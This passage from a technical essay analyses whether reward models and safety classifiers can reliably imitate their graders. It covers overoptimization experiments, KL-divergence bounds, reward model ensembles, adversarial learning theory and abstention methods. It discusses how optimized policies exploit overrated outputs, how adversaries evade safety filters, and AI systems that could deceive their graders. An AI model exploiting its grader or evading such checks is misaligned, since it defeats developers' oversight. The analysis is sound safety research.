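This is weaker evidence about imitation than it appears, because GPT-5.4 could spot the guardrail's mistakes just by being better at recognizing danger. Once the predictor knows that the guardrail has called an input safe, it only has to decide whether the input is dangerous to know whether the guardrail is wrong. The three guardrails missed between 46% and 59% of harmful inputs, so there was plenty of room to do better than them. Reproducing the guardrail's verdicts without seeing them would be better evidence that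 a model had learned the guardrail's rule.

*Regime-Conditional Verification* (Sandoval and Topcu, 2026) comes closer to such a test, although its method needs access to the classifier's internals. Sandoval and Topcu took three existing safety classifiers and had GPT-5-Nano, a small OpenAI model, judge the same conversations under a written policy. They then trained probes to predict when a classifier's verdict would differ from GPT-5-Nano's. Each probe is a weighted sum of a few thousand numbers from the classifier's internal activity. One probe handles conversations the classifier calls safe, and the other handles those it calls unsafe. The system reverses a verdict when the probe's output indicates that it is probably wrong.

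A classifier and its probes form an imitator of GPT-5-Nano. Agreement with GPT-5-Nano rose for all three classifiers on both datasets, in one case from 78.7% to 92.0%. The classifiers had learned different safety policies, yet their internal activity contained most of the information needed to predict GPT-5-Nano's verdicts with a simple formula. This supports the idea that a judge that looks complicated can follow a simple rule based on concepts other models already have.

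### From judges to people

Sandoval and Topcu also compared their corrected classifiers with human labels. GPT-5-Nano agreed with the human labels on 92% of conversations in one dataset and 93% in the other. This is far above the 62% to 71% for safety comparisons, perhaps partly because it is easier to say whether one answer is unsafe than which of two is safer. Where a classifier had agreed with people less often than GPT-5-Nano did, the correction usually increased its agreement with them. But in two of the six cases, the original classifier had agreed with people more often than GPT-5-Nano did, and correcting it to imitate GPT-5-Nano more accurately made it agree with people less.

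An imitator's disagreement with its judge and the judge's disagreement with people can add up or partly cancel. In the study by Chang and colleagues, the imitator disagreed with GPT-5 on 9.5% of cases. Five large judges agreed with the majority of human annotators on between 76.5% and 83% of 200 examples, so a typical judge disagreed with people on roughly 20%. The imitator could therefore have disagreed with people on about 10% to 30% of inputs. The measured figure was 19.5%, so imperfect imitation seems to have added little or nothing to the disagreement that already existed between judges and people.

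If an ordinary network successfully imitates a judge, that shows it can learn a fairly sophisticated rule from around 100,000 verdicts when the inputs are familiar. To extend this result to human graders, we need to know how often the judge agrees with them on the same kind of input. That agreement is direct evidence that the human verdicts are predictable, even if no one has imitated the judge.

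Failures at imitating trained judges may carry over to people more easily than successes. The 2023 imitators had a consistent teacher, plenty of verdicts and a design similar to the teacher's, and they still learned a preference for polish that failed on misleading pairs. A developer who trains a model to imitate people has noisier verdicts and usually fewer of them, so there is little reason to expect a better result on such pairs unless the training data includes them. But some failures may be specific to trained judges. A person with no odd preference for apologies can't pass one on to an imitator, although the imitator may still learn one as a shortcut.

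## What changes when an optimizer selects the inputs?

Learning curves and imitation experiments measure how well an imitator does on outputs from a fixed source. But developers build reward models to choose between outputs, and that selection changes the source. An AI system that learns to produce outputs the imitator scores highly will produce more that deserve high scores, and also more that the imitator overrates.

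Ordinary training can fail if the imitator scores some outputs too highly and an optimizer can reach them, even when the grader is simple and has no secret key. This is the main reply to the argument that ordinary training is enough because human verdicts are simple.

### Measuring selection pressure

The simplest optimizer is best-of-n sampling. The AI system, called the policy, writes n answers to a request, and the user receives the one with the highest imitator score. Reinforcement learning instead changes the policy so that high-scoring answers become more likely on the first attempt.

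Researchers usually measure how far either method has moved the policy by its KL divergence from the starting policy. To calculate this, we divide each answer's new probability by its old one, take the natural logarithm, and average over the answers the new policy gives. The result is in nats. If a policy now gives only a twentieth of its old answers, each 20 times as often as before, the divergence is ln 20 ≈ 3.0 nats.

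For best-of-n, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, use the formula

KL = ln n − (n − 1)/n.

Selection therefore amounts to 1.8 nats with 16 candidates, 5.9 with 1,000, and 10.0 with 60,000. Beyond the first few candidates, each additional nat requires about 2.7 times as many candidates.

### Two bounds

Suppose the imitator and the grader disagree on a share e of the starting policy's outputs. If they give scores rather than yes-or-no verdicts, we can count a disagreement when their scores differ by more than a stated amount. On the remaining outputs, a high imitator score means a high grader score.

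Best-of-n can select a disagreement only if at least one of the n candidates is one. Each candidate is a disagreement with probability e, so the probability of selecting one is at most n × e. With e = 10⁻⁶ and n = 60,000, the bound is 6%.

Other optimizers can do much worse at the same divergence. To see how much worse, we can use a standard inequality that also appears in the proofs of *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*. For any function f of the output, and any policy at divergence K,

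(average of f under the new policy) ≤ K + ln(average of exp(f) under the old policy).

Let f equal ln(1/e) on every disagreement and 0 elsewhere. The left side is then ln(1/e) times the new policy's probability of producing a disagreement. On the right, exp(f) equals 1/e on a share e of the old outputs and 1 on the rest, so its average is just under 2. Dividing both sides by ln(1/e) gives

probability of a disagreement ≤ (K + ln 2) / ln(1/e).

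With e = 10⁻⁶ and K = 10 nats, the bound is 10.69/13.82, or 77%. This is close to the best possible bound, because a policy that produces disagreements 76% of the time, and otherwise behaves as before, is almost exactly 10 nats from the original policy.

| Disagreement rate before selection | Best of 1,000 | Best of 60,000 | Any policy at 10 nats |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | no limit | no limit | no limit |
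| 1 in 1,000 | no limit | no limit | no limit |
| 1 in a million | 0.1% | 6% | 77% |
| 1 in a billion | 0.0001% | 0.006% | 52% |

Best-of-60,000 and the policy in the last column have the same divergence but can have very different effects. Best-of-n makes no output more than n times as likely as before. A policy limited only by a divergence of 10 nats can make a few outputs hundreds of thousands of times as likely while barely changing the probabilities of the rest.

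Neither bound guarantees much for reward models with realistic error rates. If the disagreement rate is 5%, the best-of-n bound reaches 100% at 20 candidates and the general bound reaches it at 2.3 nats. To rely on the third row of the table, a developer would first need roughly 3 million test verdicts with no disagreements, as calculated earlier.

These are upper limits, and many disagreements are harmless. If the imitator scores a good answer too low, an optimizer avoids that answer. Only overrated answers cause trouble, and only if they score higher than the good ones.

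### A simple grader can be enough

The toy imitator that missed the fifth warning sign disagrees with its grader only on outputs that have that sign and exactly two of the others. These are about 0.04% of all outputs.

If a developer uses this imitator only as a filter, little changes. It passes 69% of outputs, including all the disagreements, so disagreements rise to about 0.05% of the outputs that pass.

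Now suppose the developer also wants helpful answers, so the policy writes 1,000 candidates, discards those the imitator flags, and returns the most helpful of the rest. Suppose also that the fifth sign is a list of exact quantities, and that the most helpful answers to pass the filter have this sign and exactly two of the others. There is a 31% chance that at least one of the 1,000 candidates is of this kind, in which case the user receives an answer that the grader would have flagged. This happens about 800 times as often as before, even though the grader's rule is still a vote on five features.

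Much therefore depends on what the optimizer is rewarded for. *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023), from the research organization FAR AI, makes a similar distinction about models that help train or check another model. The main system is more likely to exploit a helper model if the helper's output is its training signal than if it pursues a goal largely independent of that output. The likelihood also depends on the main system's capabilities.

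### Low error and high regret

In learning theory, a policy's regret is the gap between the true reward it earns by following the imitator and the most it could have earned. Without a limit on the optimizer, no average error above zero, however small, guarantees a small regret.

Suppose the grader's scores run from 0 to 1, and the imitator copies them exactly except on one output in a million, where the grader gives 0 and the imitator gives 2. The imitator's average error is 0.000002. A policy that maximizes the imitator's score produces only these outputs, so its true reward is 0. Making them a thousand times rarer would reduce the average error a thousandfold but leave the policy's regret unchanged.

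How much a limit on selection pressure helps depends on the type of limit. Suppose the developer will accept disagreements in 5% of the optimized policy's outputs. For best-of-60,000, a disagreement rate of 8 in 10 million on the starting policy is low enough. For an arbitrary policy with the same KL divergence from the starting policy, about 10 nats, the general bound requires a rate of about 10⁻⁹³.

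That number is plausible because any particular long answer is very improbable. If the starting policy gives each word of a particular 180-word answer a probability of one third, the whole answer has a probability of about 10⁻⁸⁶. A policy could give that one answer to 5% of requests with a KL divergence of only 9.7 nats from the starting policy. The bound does not establish whether any realistic training process would find such an answer.

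Some theoretical work on reward models addresses this mismatch. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* cites a proof by Zhu, Jordan and Jiao that a policy can fail if it is optimized against the reward model that best fits the comparisons, with no adjustment for uncertainty. A pessimistic version, which lowers the scores of answers whose reward the data leave uncertain, succeeds if the data cover the relevant answers well enough. *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (2025) observes that several earlier analyses of best-of-n worked out the trade-off between reward and KL divergence but gave no guarantee about performance when the estimated reward differs from the true one.

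### Overoptimization with a gold grader

Gao and colleagues measured the effect with a gold grader, a reward model with 6 billion parameters. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of answers, always marking the answer with the higher gold score as preferred. They held out a tenth of the pairs for testing and trained imitators with 3 million to 3 billion parameters on the rest. They then optimized a policy against an imitator and scored the results with the gold grader.

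The gold score rose at first and later fell, even as the imitator's score went on rising. Writing d for the square root of the KL divergence, the researchers found that the gain in gold score followed

- d × (α − βd) for best-of-n, and
- d × (α − β log d) for reinforcement learning,

where α and β are constants that depend on the imitator. By the best-of-n formula, the gain peaks at d = α/2β and is back to zero at twice that distance, or four times the divergence. For reinforcement learning, it returns to zero at about 7.4 times the divergence of the peak. The researchers had settled on the best-of-n formula using data from at most 1,000 candidates, before they tested it with 60,000.

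Independent, normally distributed noise in the imitator's scores would not by itself explain the fall in the gold score. Suppose an imitator's score were the gold score plus such noise, with half the gold score's variance. Choosing answers with higher imitator scores would partly select for noise that happened to be positive, but each extra point would still bring an average of 1/(1 + 0.5) = 0.67 points of gold score. The gold score would rise more slowly than the imitator's but never fall. Gao and colleagues conclude that either the noise has a different form or something besides noise contributes to the fall. For example, the imitators may make systematic mistakes on unusual answers.

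The gold grader was an ordinary network with the same GPT-3 architecture as the models trained to imitate it, and its recorded preferences contained no random errors. Overoptimization still occurred, which is the clearest evidence that it doesn't require a function that is cryptographically hard to learn.

The same experiments show that ordinary learning helps, since larger imitators and more comparisons both led to higher gold scores. Training four times on the same comparisons made no difference to the gold score, while using four times as many comparisons improved it substantially. Gao and colleagues also found weak evidence that two imitators with the same error on held-out comparisons withstand optimization about equally well, whatever their size. Average error may therefore help a developer choose which of two imitators is safer to optimize against, although it doesn't show when to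 stop optimizing.

The developer can't learn this from KL divergence either, unless the optimization method is fixed. Reinforcement learning used far more divergence than best-of-n to achieve the same improvement, and it also reached a higher divergence before the gold score fell. The general bound would allow it to do much worse than best-of-n at the same divergence, so its results in these experiments were far from the worst case. Gao and colleagues point out that some changes to a policy add divergence without affecting either score, while a small, well-targeted change could alter its behavior a great deal. Penalizing divergence affected the gold score in much the same way as stopping training early, although the researchers suspected that this result depended on their training settings.

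When the researchers compared policies with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters, the larger policy did not seem to be better at exploiting the imitator. The gold scores peaked at almost the same divergence, and the gap between imitator and gold scores was nearly the same. Both models are tiny by current standards, so this isn't good evidence about a policy that can reason about how its grader works.

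The pattern has persisted. Lambert describes it as recurring in RLHF training runs, where the training reward keeps climbing while other evaluations peak and then decline. In *UMM-RM*, Fu and Xue (2026) trained policies against several small reward models and used a 13-billion-parameter model as the gold grader. With an ordinary reward model based on TinyLlama, the gold score rose early and then collapsed. Their own design trains several specialized copies of parts of the network, then merges them by averaging their weights. With this design, gold scores reached a higher peak and then declined, but stayed well above those of the ordinary model.

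These were weak imitators, so their collapse is less surprising than a good imitator's would be. In a separate test on Anthropic's helpfulness comparisons, an ordinary TinyLlama reward model was right less than half the time, and the best merged version 57.6% of the time.

### Reward models that agree until selection begins

The experiments with gold graders don't show whether good performance on familiar data limits how an imitator might behave on unfamiliar data. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues at Google tested this in *Helping or Herding?* (2023). For each of three tasks, at each of three model sizes, they trained 25 reward models on the same data. They pretrained five networks that differed only in their random seeds, then fine-tuned each five times with different seeds.

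On familiar data, the 25 models were about equally accurate. For the largest size, accuracy on the helpfulness data averaged 69.2%, with a standard deviation of 0.6 points. But when two models from different pretraining runs each picked the best of 16 answers, they chose different ones more than half the time, both for helpfulness and for summaries. Some of these differences must be harmless, since several of the 16 answers may be about equally good. That does not as easily explain why models from other pretraining runs rated the chosen answers significantly lower than the model that had chosen them. This gap did not disappear with larger models.

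As reinforcement learning went on, the reward models agreed less about how to rank the policy's summaries, particularly when the penalty for divergence was small. The preference data did little to determine the models' behavior on these new outputs, so chance differences in pretraining determined it.

This also affects how developers check for overoptimization. Bai and colleagues trained two reward models on separate halves of their data, then used one to train the policy and the other to measure its progress. Eisenstein and colleagues argue that this may understate overoptimization, because both models were pretrained on the same data. Their own results support the concern. A larger evaluator trained on the same preference data as the reward models detected less overoptimization than a separate language model that had never seen those data.

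One remedy is to combine several reward models, in the hope that they make different mistakes. Averaging the scores of five models from different pretraining runs worked best. In best-of-n tests on summarization, the chosen summaries beat those of the starting policy 90% of the time, compared with 87.3% for five models that shared a pretraining run and 85.3% for a typical single model. Using the lowest of the five scores was generally worse than the alternatives.

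Combining models did not help where they all made the same mistake:

- Policies trained for helpfulness began to write about half their answers as lists. In the preference data, only about 8% of answers had that format, and it was no more common among preferred answers than among rejected ones.
- Summaries trained on human preferences doubled in length and copied more from the original post.
- Summaries trained for factual accuracy became shorter and left out numbers, presumably because a summary that claims less has less to get wrong.

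The example of lists shows that a divergence limit gives little protection against a change of style. If the starting policy also used lists 8% of the time, optimization could raise this to 50% with a divergence of only 0.6 nats.

For the same reason, the number of models in a group can be misleading. If five models each overrated a different, independent 1% of outputs, all five would overrate only one output in 10 billion. But if they also share a blind spot that covers one output in a thousand, adding more models of the same kind won't reduce it, and when an optimizer picks the best of 1,000 candidates, there is a 63% chance that at least one of them falls in the blind spot. Eisenstein and colleagues suggest that far from the training data, all the models may extrapolate in the same wrong direction, so their agreement there looks like confidence.

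### How much optimization the data can support

If more data makes an imitator safer to optimize against, a developer would like to know how much safer. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* starts with a simplified model. Each possible answer has a true reward, drawn independently from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, and a given request makes a random share p of all answers relevant. The developer has M comparisons, and the policy may move at most K nats from the starting policy. However cleverly the developer uses the data, the average gain in true reward is then at most

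σ × √(2 × min{K, ln(1 + 2pM)}).

Both limits in this formula follow from the fact that the highest of N draws from a normal distribution is typically about √(2 ln N) standard deviations above the average. The first limit applies because a budget of K nats is roughly enough to pick the best of exp(K) answers. The second applies because M comparisons involve at most 2M answers, of which about 2pM are relevant to the request. The developer has learned nothing about any other answers. The paper also shows how to choose the comparisons to get within a constant factor of the maximum.

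Suppose there are 100,000 comparisons and every answer is relevant to every request. The data limit is ln(200,001) = 12.2 nats, and optimization beyond that cannot raise the maximum gain. Doubling the data raises the limit by ln 2, or about 0.69 nats, which is roughly how much optimization best-of-n adds when the number of candidates doubles. The largest possible gain rises by less than 3%, a poor return when each human comparison costs a dollar or more.

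The experiments used a 70-billion-parameter reward model as the gold grader and imitators with 0.6 billion to 4 billion parameters. The researchers collected between 600 and 300,000 comparisons on up to 1,000 real chatbot requests, then tested each imitator on 128 new requests with 8,192 answers each. For each amount of data, they found the number of candidates that gave the highest average gold score.

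That peak grew roughly in proportion to the square root of ln M. The formula explained 97% to 99% of the variation between imitators trained on different amounts of data, and about 95% to 96% when the researchers added random errors to a third of the labels. Results were similar when they replaced best-of-n with an idealized form of reinforcement learning, which reweights the sampled answers by their imitator scores.

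The good fit is convincing evidence that returns diminish very quickly, but weaker evidence for the exact formula. For the smallest imitator with clean labels, the square root of ln M explained 99.2% of the variation, and ln M without the square root explained 99.0%. With noisy labels, ln M did slightly better. The larger imitators favored the square root more clearly. The fits describe the height of the peak rather than how many nats it took to get there, so 0.69 nats per doubling remains a prediction of the model.

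In the model, every answer's reward is independent, so a comparison gives no information about answers outside it, as in the no-free-lunch theorem. A real reward model learns from some answers that insults are bad and applies this to others. The proof also assumes an imitator that scores each answer by its expected reward given all the data. Optimizing harder against such an imitator never lowers the average true reward. The model can therefore explain why gains level off, but not why the gold score eventually fell in the experiments by Gao and colleagues.

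### Avoiding robust graders altogether

Some alignment researchers think developers should avoid any design that needs a grader to withstand strong optimization. In one such design, an AI system proposes plans and tries to get the highest possible evaluation from a grader. In another, it searches all possible plans for the one that maximizes a fixed formula. Both designs give the system a reason to look for plans that the evaluation gets badly wrong.

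The argument relies on the number of possible plans, which grows exponentially with their length. If a plan has 50 steps with 10 options at each, there are 10⁵⁰ possible plans. Even if the grader badly overrates only one plan in 10²⁰, it overrates 10³⁰ plans, and a complete search would find the worst of them. Nobody could test a grader on enough plans to rule out an error rate this low.

The proposed alternative is to train a system that cares about the outcome itself. An employee who wants customers to be well served has no reason to manipulate the satisfaction survey, unlike one who wants high scores. Similarly, a system with the right aims would try to avoid plans that exploit flaws in its own judgment. It would also consider only a few plans at a time, as people do. If it considered three plans drawn at random, the chance that any was overrated would be at most 3 in 10²⁰.

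Critics object that searching for high-scoring plans is useful, so developers who give it up could lose to those who don't. Supporters answer that a complete search is wasteful as well as dangerous, and that sensible planners spend most of their effort deciding what to consider. Critics also note that people fall for scams and join cults, sometimes because of ideas they came up with themselves. A system that does as much thinking as a whole society might come across many more such ideas.

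A more serious objection is that this design may only move the difficulty to training, which could give the system the wrong aims. To prefer this design, we would need to compare the chance of that with the chance that a system deceives its grader. The two problems are also hard to separate in current practice, because developers use reward models to train policies. If a reward model overrates confident nonsense, a policy trained on its scores may learn to value confident nonsense, even if it never reasons about the reward model.

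The argument also applies most strongly to a fixed grader that must score every plan. A developer can relax these conditions by collecting new verdicts as the system changes, or by letting the grader decline to judge a plan it doesn't understand.

### Failing under selection and being unlearnable

An imitator that fails under optimization has not learned its grader well enough for that use, but its failure doesn't show that no imitator could. After the best-of-1,000 selection described above, the developer could show the grader a few dozen of the chosen answers. The grader would flag all those with the fifth sign and exactly two others, and the developer could find what the imitator had missed with a simple tally.

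*Towards a theory of inference-time alignment with unknown rewards* studies when this kind of selection is learnable. The learner must pick an acceptable answer from k candidates drawn from a starting policy, which gives acceptable answers with probability at least γ. It trains on similar sets of candidates, each labeled with the grader's verdict. Its error rate counts only the answers it picks. For a 99% chance that at least one candidate is acceptable, it needs about (1/γ) × ln 100 candidates, or 46 if γ is 10%.

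The paper proves that a class of graders is learnable in this sense exactly when its "alignment dimension" is finite. The alignment dimension is the largest number of answer pairs for which every way of labeling one answer in each pair acceptable and the other unacceptable matches some grader in the class. A class of dimension d must therefore contain at least 2ᵈ graders. The class of all 10,000-bit rules has a dimension of at most 10,000, so a finite number of examples is enough to learn to select well under any of them.

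But pseudorandom functions with a 128-bit key have a dimension of at most 128, so they are also learnable under the theorem, which ignores computing time. For graders with short rules, the theorem shows that selecting from candidates doesn't by itself make learning require an impossible amount of data, but not that a neural network trained in the usual way would find the right rule.

An optimizer can even make a grader easier to learn, because it concentrates on inputs the imitator gets wrong. Suppose an imitator has 100 separate blind spots like the one-in-a-million rule described earlier. Correcting them all by random sampling would take about 100 million verdicts. If an optimizer exposed them one at a time, 100 examples of each would be enough, or 10,000 verdicts in all, provided that correcting one blind spot didn't create another. This would not work on a pseudorandom part of the grader.

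## Can a realistic adversary find the inputs that are hard?

An optimizer finds an imitator's mistakes by following the scores it gives, while a hostile user looks for them deliberately and can choose each input after seeing how the imitator handled the last one. Whether such an adversary can defeat an imitator of an otherwise learnable grader depends on what the adversary can compute, what it knows about the grader and how often it can try.

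### Learning against an opponent

PAC learning assumes that inputs come from a fixed source. The mistake-bound model, which Nick Littlestone introduced in the 1980s, drops that assumption. Bun, Cohen and Desai (2024), in *Private PAC Learning May be Harder than Online Learning*, describe it as a game. The adversary picks a grader from a known class, and each round then has three steps:

1. The adversary chooses an input and shows it to the learner.
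2. The learner predicts the verdict.
3. The adversary reveals the true verdict.

The learner succeeds if its total number of mistakes stays below a polynomial limit, whatever the adversary does, and if it needs only polynomial time per round.

With unlimited computing time, the halving algorithm can predict a grader's verdicts very well. It keeps a list of every possible grader that fits the verdicts so far and predicts the verdict most of them would give. Each wrong prediction eliminates at least half the list. The warning-sign grader has 15,504 possible versions, so the algorithm makes at most 13 mistakes. For a rule of 10,000 bits, it makes at most 10,000. Even for a pseudorandom function with a 128-bit key, it makes at most 128, but it would have to keep track of 2¹²⁸ candidates.

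As with PAC learning, the obstacle is computing time rather than information. We can turn any efficient learner that does well in this game into an efficient PAC learner by feeding it random examples and keeping the result. At first, researchers did not know whether the reverse was true.

### Blum's separation

In *Separating Distribution-Free and Mistake-Bound Learning Models over the Boolean Domain*, Blum constructed a class of graders that an efficient learner can imitate when the inputs come from any fixed source, but not when an adversary chooses their order. The result assumes that one-way functions exist.

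The construction resembles a very long series of numbered tickets that the grader generates from a secret seed. Someone who has ticket 500 can quickly work out any later ticket and its verdict, even billions of places ahead. But without the seed, they can't work out ticket 499 or the verdict on ticket 500 itself.

When tickets come from a fixed source, the learner keeps the lowest-numbered flagged ticket it has seen, uses it to predict the verdicts on all later tickets, and passes all earlier ones. Blum's formula gives (1/ε) × ln(1/δ) as a sufficient number of verdicts, where ε is the maximum disagreement rate and 1 − δ is the confidence. For a disagreement rate of at most 5% with 95% confidence, 60 verdicts are enough.

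An adversary can defeat this learner, and any other efficient one, by starting with the last ticket and counting down. Each new ticket comes before all those the learner has seen, and the true verdicts on those don't help it predict the new one, so it can only guess and is wrong about half the time. Blum proved that the class stays hard even if the learner can also ask for verdicts on inputs it chooses.

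Bun and colleagues describe a second class with the same property. Suppose a grader flags any answer that recommends more than a secret limit of a drug, somewhere between 1 and 1,024 milligrams. The halving algorithm finds the limit by binary search and makes at most 10 mistakes. Suppose instead that encryption hides the doses so that the learner can tell only which of two is larger. If the doses come from a fixed source, the learner can still do well by remembering the highest dose that passed. But if the limit is near the middle, an adversary can work inward from both ends, each time choosing at random between the lowest unused safe dose and the highest unused unsafe one. Each new dose lies between all the safe and all the unsafe doses so far, so the learner is wrong about half the time, or around 512 times.

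In both examples, the adversary needs very little computing power if it has the secret. Without the seed, someone holding ticket 500 can produce only later tickets, and the learner can predict those too. Without the encryption key, nobody can produce the encrypted doses in the required order. The separations therefore describe an adversary who knows more about the grader than the learner does. An adversary could gain that advantage if an employee leaked a grader's private instructions, but most users who try to get past a safety filter know less about it than its developer.

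### Inputs that nobody can generate

The standard PAC definition also gives the adversary unrealistic power, because the learner must succeed on every source of inputs, including those that no feasible computation could sample from. *Samplability makes learning easier* (Blanc, Koch and colleagues, 2025) studies what happens if an efficient process has to generate the inputs. It measures a source by the size of its generator, a circuit that turns random bits into inputs. A language model is a generator of this kind, so any answer an AI system produces comes from an efficiently generated source.

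Their proofs use what they call evasive sets. In the most useful kind, checking whether an input belongs to the set is easy, but generating many different members is not. No set can evade a generator completely, since a circuit can always store a few members and output those. Blanc and colleagues therefore say that a set evades a generator if, apart from some list of k members, the generator produces members of the set with probability below ε.

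A class of graders could pass everything outside an evasive set and give arbitrary verdicts inside it. If an adversary could draw inputs evenly from the set, learning such a grader would require seeing a large share of the set's members, and there may be exponentially many. Against an efficient generator, a learner only needs to memorize the verdicts it has seen and pass everything else.

This learner can be wrong only on members of the set that it has not seen. Members outside the list of k contribute less than ε to its error. If a member on the list appears with probability p, the chance that it is missing from m examples is about e^(−pm), so it adds about p × e^(−pm) to the expected error. That is never more than 1/(em), where e ≈ 2.718, because common members are likely to have appeared already and rare ones matter little. The expected error is therefore at most

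ε + k/(em).

With k = 1,000, ε = 1% and 100,000 examples, this comes to about 1.4%.

Blanc and colleagues prove that such a class exists without relying on unproven assumptions. A set chosen at random is very likely to work, because any one generator has a tiny chance of producing many of its members and the number of small circuits is limited. But nobody can compute membership in this set efficiently, so no practical grader could belong to the class.

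For graders that are easy to compute, the result assumes that one-way functions exist and that there are large evasive sets with an efficient membership test. The second assumption is a new conjecture. Proving it would also prove that P ≠ NP, so a proof is unlikely soon. As evidence for the conjecture, Blanc and colleagues show that it holds in an idealized setting where every circuit can query the same random function.

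An evasive set has to defeat every efficient generator, including one with secrets built in. Digitally signed messages are easy to check and hard to forge, but they do not form an evasive set, because a small circuit with the signing key built in could produce any number of them. For the same reason, the theorem does not rule out Blum's adversary, who is efficient and has the seed.

The theorem does not make pseudorandom graders learnable either, because they are hard to imitate on uniformly random inputs, which are very easy to generate. It helps only when the hard inputs are hard to produce. Blanc and colleagues conclude that hardness results for standard PAC learning may be too pessimistic, but they say that efficient generation is only a minimum requirement for realistic inputs.

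### Slightly stronger generators

The same techniques give a less reassuring result. For any generator size s, there is a class of graders that a learner can imitate from a polynomial number of verdicts if the generator has at most s gates. Imitating that class takes exponentially many verdicts if the generator can be larger by a factor of about n × log s, where n is the number of features.

Suppose there are 128 features and the smaller generator has a million gates. Ignoring constant factors, the larger one has about 2.5 billion. For a disagreement rate of around 10%, the learner needs about 2 billion verdicts against the smaller generator, which is already a lot, and about 9 × 10¹⁸ against the larger one. A 2,500-fold increase in gates counts as slight in complexity theory and is not large by the standards of AI development. The biggest reward model in the Anthropic study had 4,000 times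 as many parameters as the smallest.

An imitator that works well on the outputs of one AI system could therefore, in principle, fail on those of a stronger system, and no feasible amount of new data would fix it. The proof gives no reason to think this is likely, because it relies on a class of graders built around a set that the larger generator can sample and the smaller one can't, with arbitrary verdicts on that set. Blanc and colleagues prove a similar result for efficiently computable graders, assuming one-way functions exist, but those graders apply a pseudorandom function inside the set. A developer who replaces the policy with a stronger model still has a reason to measure the disagreement rate again.

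Both results carry over to the game in which the adversary picks each input in turn. An adversary with unlimited computing power can force 2ⁿ/2 mistakes on a suitable class, or about 10³⁸ for 128 features. An adversary with s gates can force only about s × log s mistakes on the same class, or around 20 million for a million gates. The learner passes everything by default and remembers each input it learns was flagged, so it never gets the same input wrong twice. For a different class, a somewhat larger adversary can again force exponentially many mistakes. In these games, the adversary may also make up the verdicts as it goes, as long as some grader in the class fits them all, whereas a real grader's verdicts don't change to suit the attacker.

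### Retraining on the adversary's inputs

The mistake-bound model corresponds to a practical defense in which the developer collects the inputs that attackers use, asks the grader for verdicts on them and retrains the imitator. If the imitator has missed a simple rule, a few of these verdicts can improve it more than thousands of verdicts on random inputs, just as verdicts on the answers an optimizer selects can.

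However, the model assumes that the learner finds out the true verdict after every input, and few developers can afford this. Suppose a developer has the grader check a random 1% of outputs and corrects the imitator whenever a check reveals a mistake. An attacker can then exploit each mistake about 100 times, on average, before the developer notices, so the limit of 13 mistakes for the warning-sign grader becomes about 1,300. Checking suspicious-looking outputs would reduce this number, but only if the imitator's mistakes look suspicious.

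The adversary's own inputs are not always the best ones to train on. *Limitations of Using Identical Distributions for Training and Testing* (2025) proves that, if one-way functions exist, there are classes and test sources for which a learner succeeds only by training on some other source. This holds even when the test source is easy to generate. In the proof, the helpful training source's choice of inputs encodes a hint about the class that the test source does not provide. The construction is artificial, but developers already do something similar when they write examples to illustrate each part of their guidelines. Such examples may teach an imitator more than many attacks that all exploit the same gap.

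### Abstaining on unfamiliar inputs

An imitator doesn't have to judge every input. It can decline and pass the difficult ones to the grader. Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues (2020), in *Beyond Perturbations*, showed that this makes learning possible even when test inputs bear no relation to the training inputs. In their framework, PQ learning, P is the source of the training inputs and Q is the source of the test inputs. The learner gets verdicts on inputs from P and sees a sample of inputs from Q without verdicts. It must keep two rates low:

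- the share of inputs from Q that it judges incorrectly, not counting those it declines to judge
- the share of inputs from P that it declines to judge.

Rejections are measured on P, even though the learner will face Q, because no useful limit on rejections from Q can hold in general. If Q contains only inputs unlike anything in training, the learner should reject them all. The rejection rate on Q is at most the rate on P plus the total variation distance between the two sources, which is the largest difference in probability that they give to any set of inputs. If attackers account for 10% of traffic and the rest is ordinary, the learner will reject at most 10 percentage points more of this traffic than of ordinary traffic.

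The sample from Q is essential. Without it, an attacker who finds one mistake can send the same input repeatedly, and an imitator that decided in advance what to reject will be wrong every time. Rejecting everything the training data leave uncertain is not a workable substitute, because it can mean rejecting every test input, even when P and Q are the same (Kalai and Kanade, 2021, *Towards optimally abstaining from prediction with OOD test examples*).

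Goldwasser and colleagues' algorithm, Rejectron, trains an ordinary imitator and then looks for another rule that agrees with it on every training input but disagrees on many test inputs. It rejects all inputs on which the two disagree and repeats the search on the remaining inputs until it finds no such rule.

Suppose half of a new batch of outputs has the fifth warning sign, which the toy imitator missed, and exactly two of the others. The correct five-sign rule probably fits all of a small training set, because such outputs make up only 0.04% of ordinary ones, but its labels differ from the imitator's on half the new batch. Rejectron can reject the outputs on which the two rules differ without determining which rule is right, and it rejects very few ordinary outputs in doing so. The proof of its accuracy likewise relies on the grader's true rule always being among the candidates, which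 means the search can't stop while the imitator is still wrong on many of the inputs Rejectron accepts.

The guarantee also covers an adversary who knows the training data, the grader's rule and the imitator, and then designs the whole batch, because the algorithm decides what to reject only after seeing the batch. A chatbot that must answer immediately can't wait for a batch, but Goldwasser and colleagues suggest that a daily check would still help find harmful material that got through.

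A small experiment with handwritten letters simulated a spammer by repeating the images that a trained classifier got wrong. It also added capital letters to the test set when the training set had only lowercase ones. A variant of the algorithm that needs no training labels was highly accurate on the letters it accepted, and most of the letters it rejected were the spammer's images or capitals.

### What abstention costs

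In the worst case, PQ learning needs on the order of d/ε² verdicts to get both rates down to ε, where d is the VC dimension, a measure of how many different rules the class contains. Ordinary noiseless learning needs only about d/ε. Suppose a toy grader has a list of four or five signs, chosen from 20, and flags outputs that show at least three of them. If we know this but not which signs are on the list, there are 20,349 possible rules, so d is at most 14. Goldwasser and colleagues' formula then requires about 630,000 verdicts, and as many test inputs without verdicts, to guarantee with 95% confidence that at most 10% of judgments on test inputs are wrong and at most 5% of ordinary outputs are rejected. The ordinary formula for short rules requires about 260 verdicts for a 5% disagreement rate. A real learner might need far fewer verdicts than the guarantee requires, but the d/ε² rate is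 unavoidable for some classes.

Noise is a bigger problem for human graders. If the best available rule disagrees with a share η of recorded verdicts, no method can guarantee that errors and rejections together stay below about √η, ignoring a constant factor. That limit is 10% with 1% noise and 45% with 20% noise, the higher estimate for people comparing chatbot answers. A guarantee of 45% is of little practical use. Purely random errors may do less damage, because the bound allows for any pattern of errors, but the theory suits consistent judge models much better than people.

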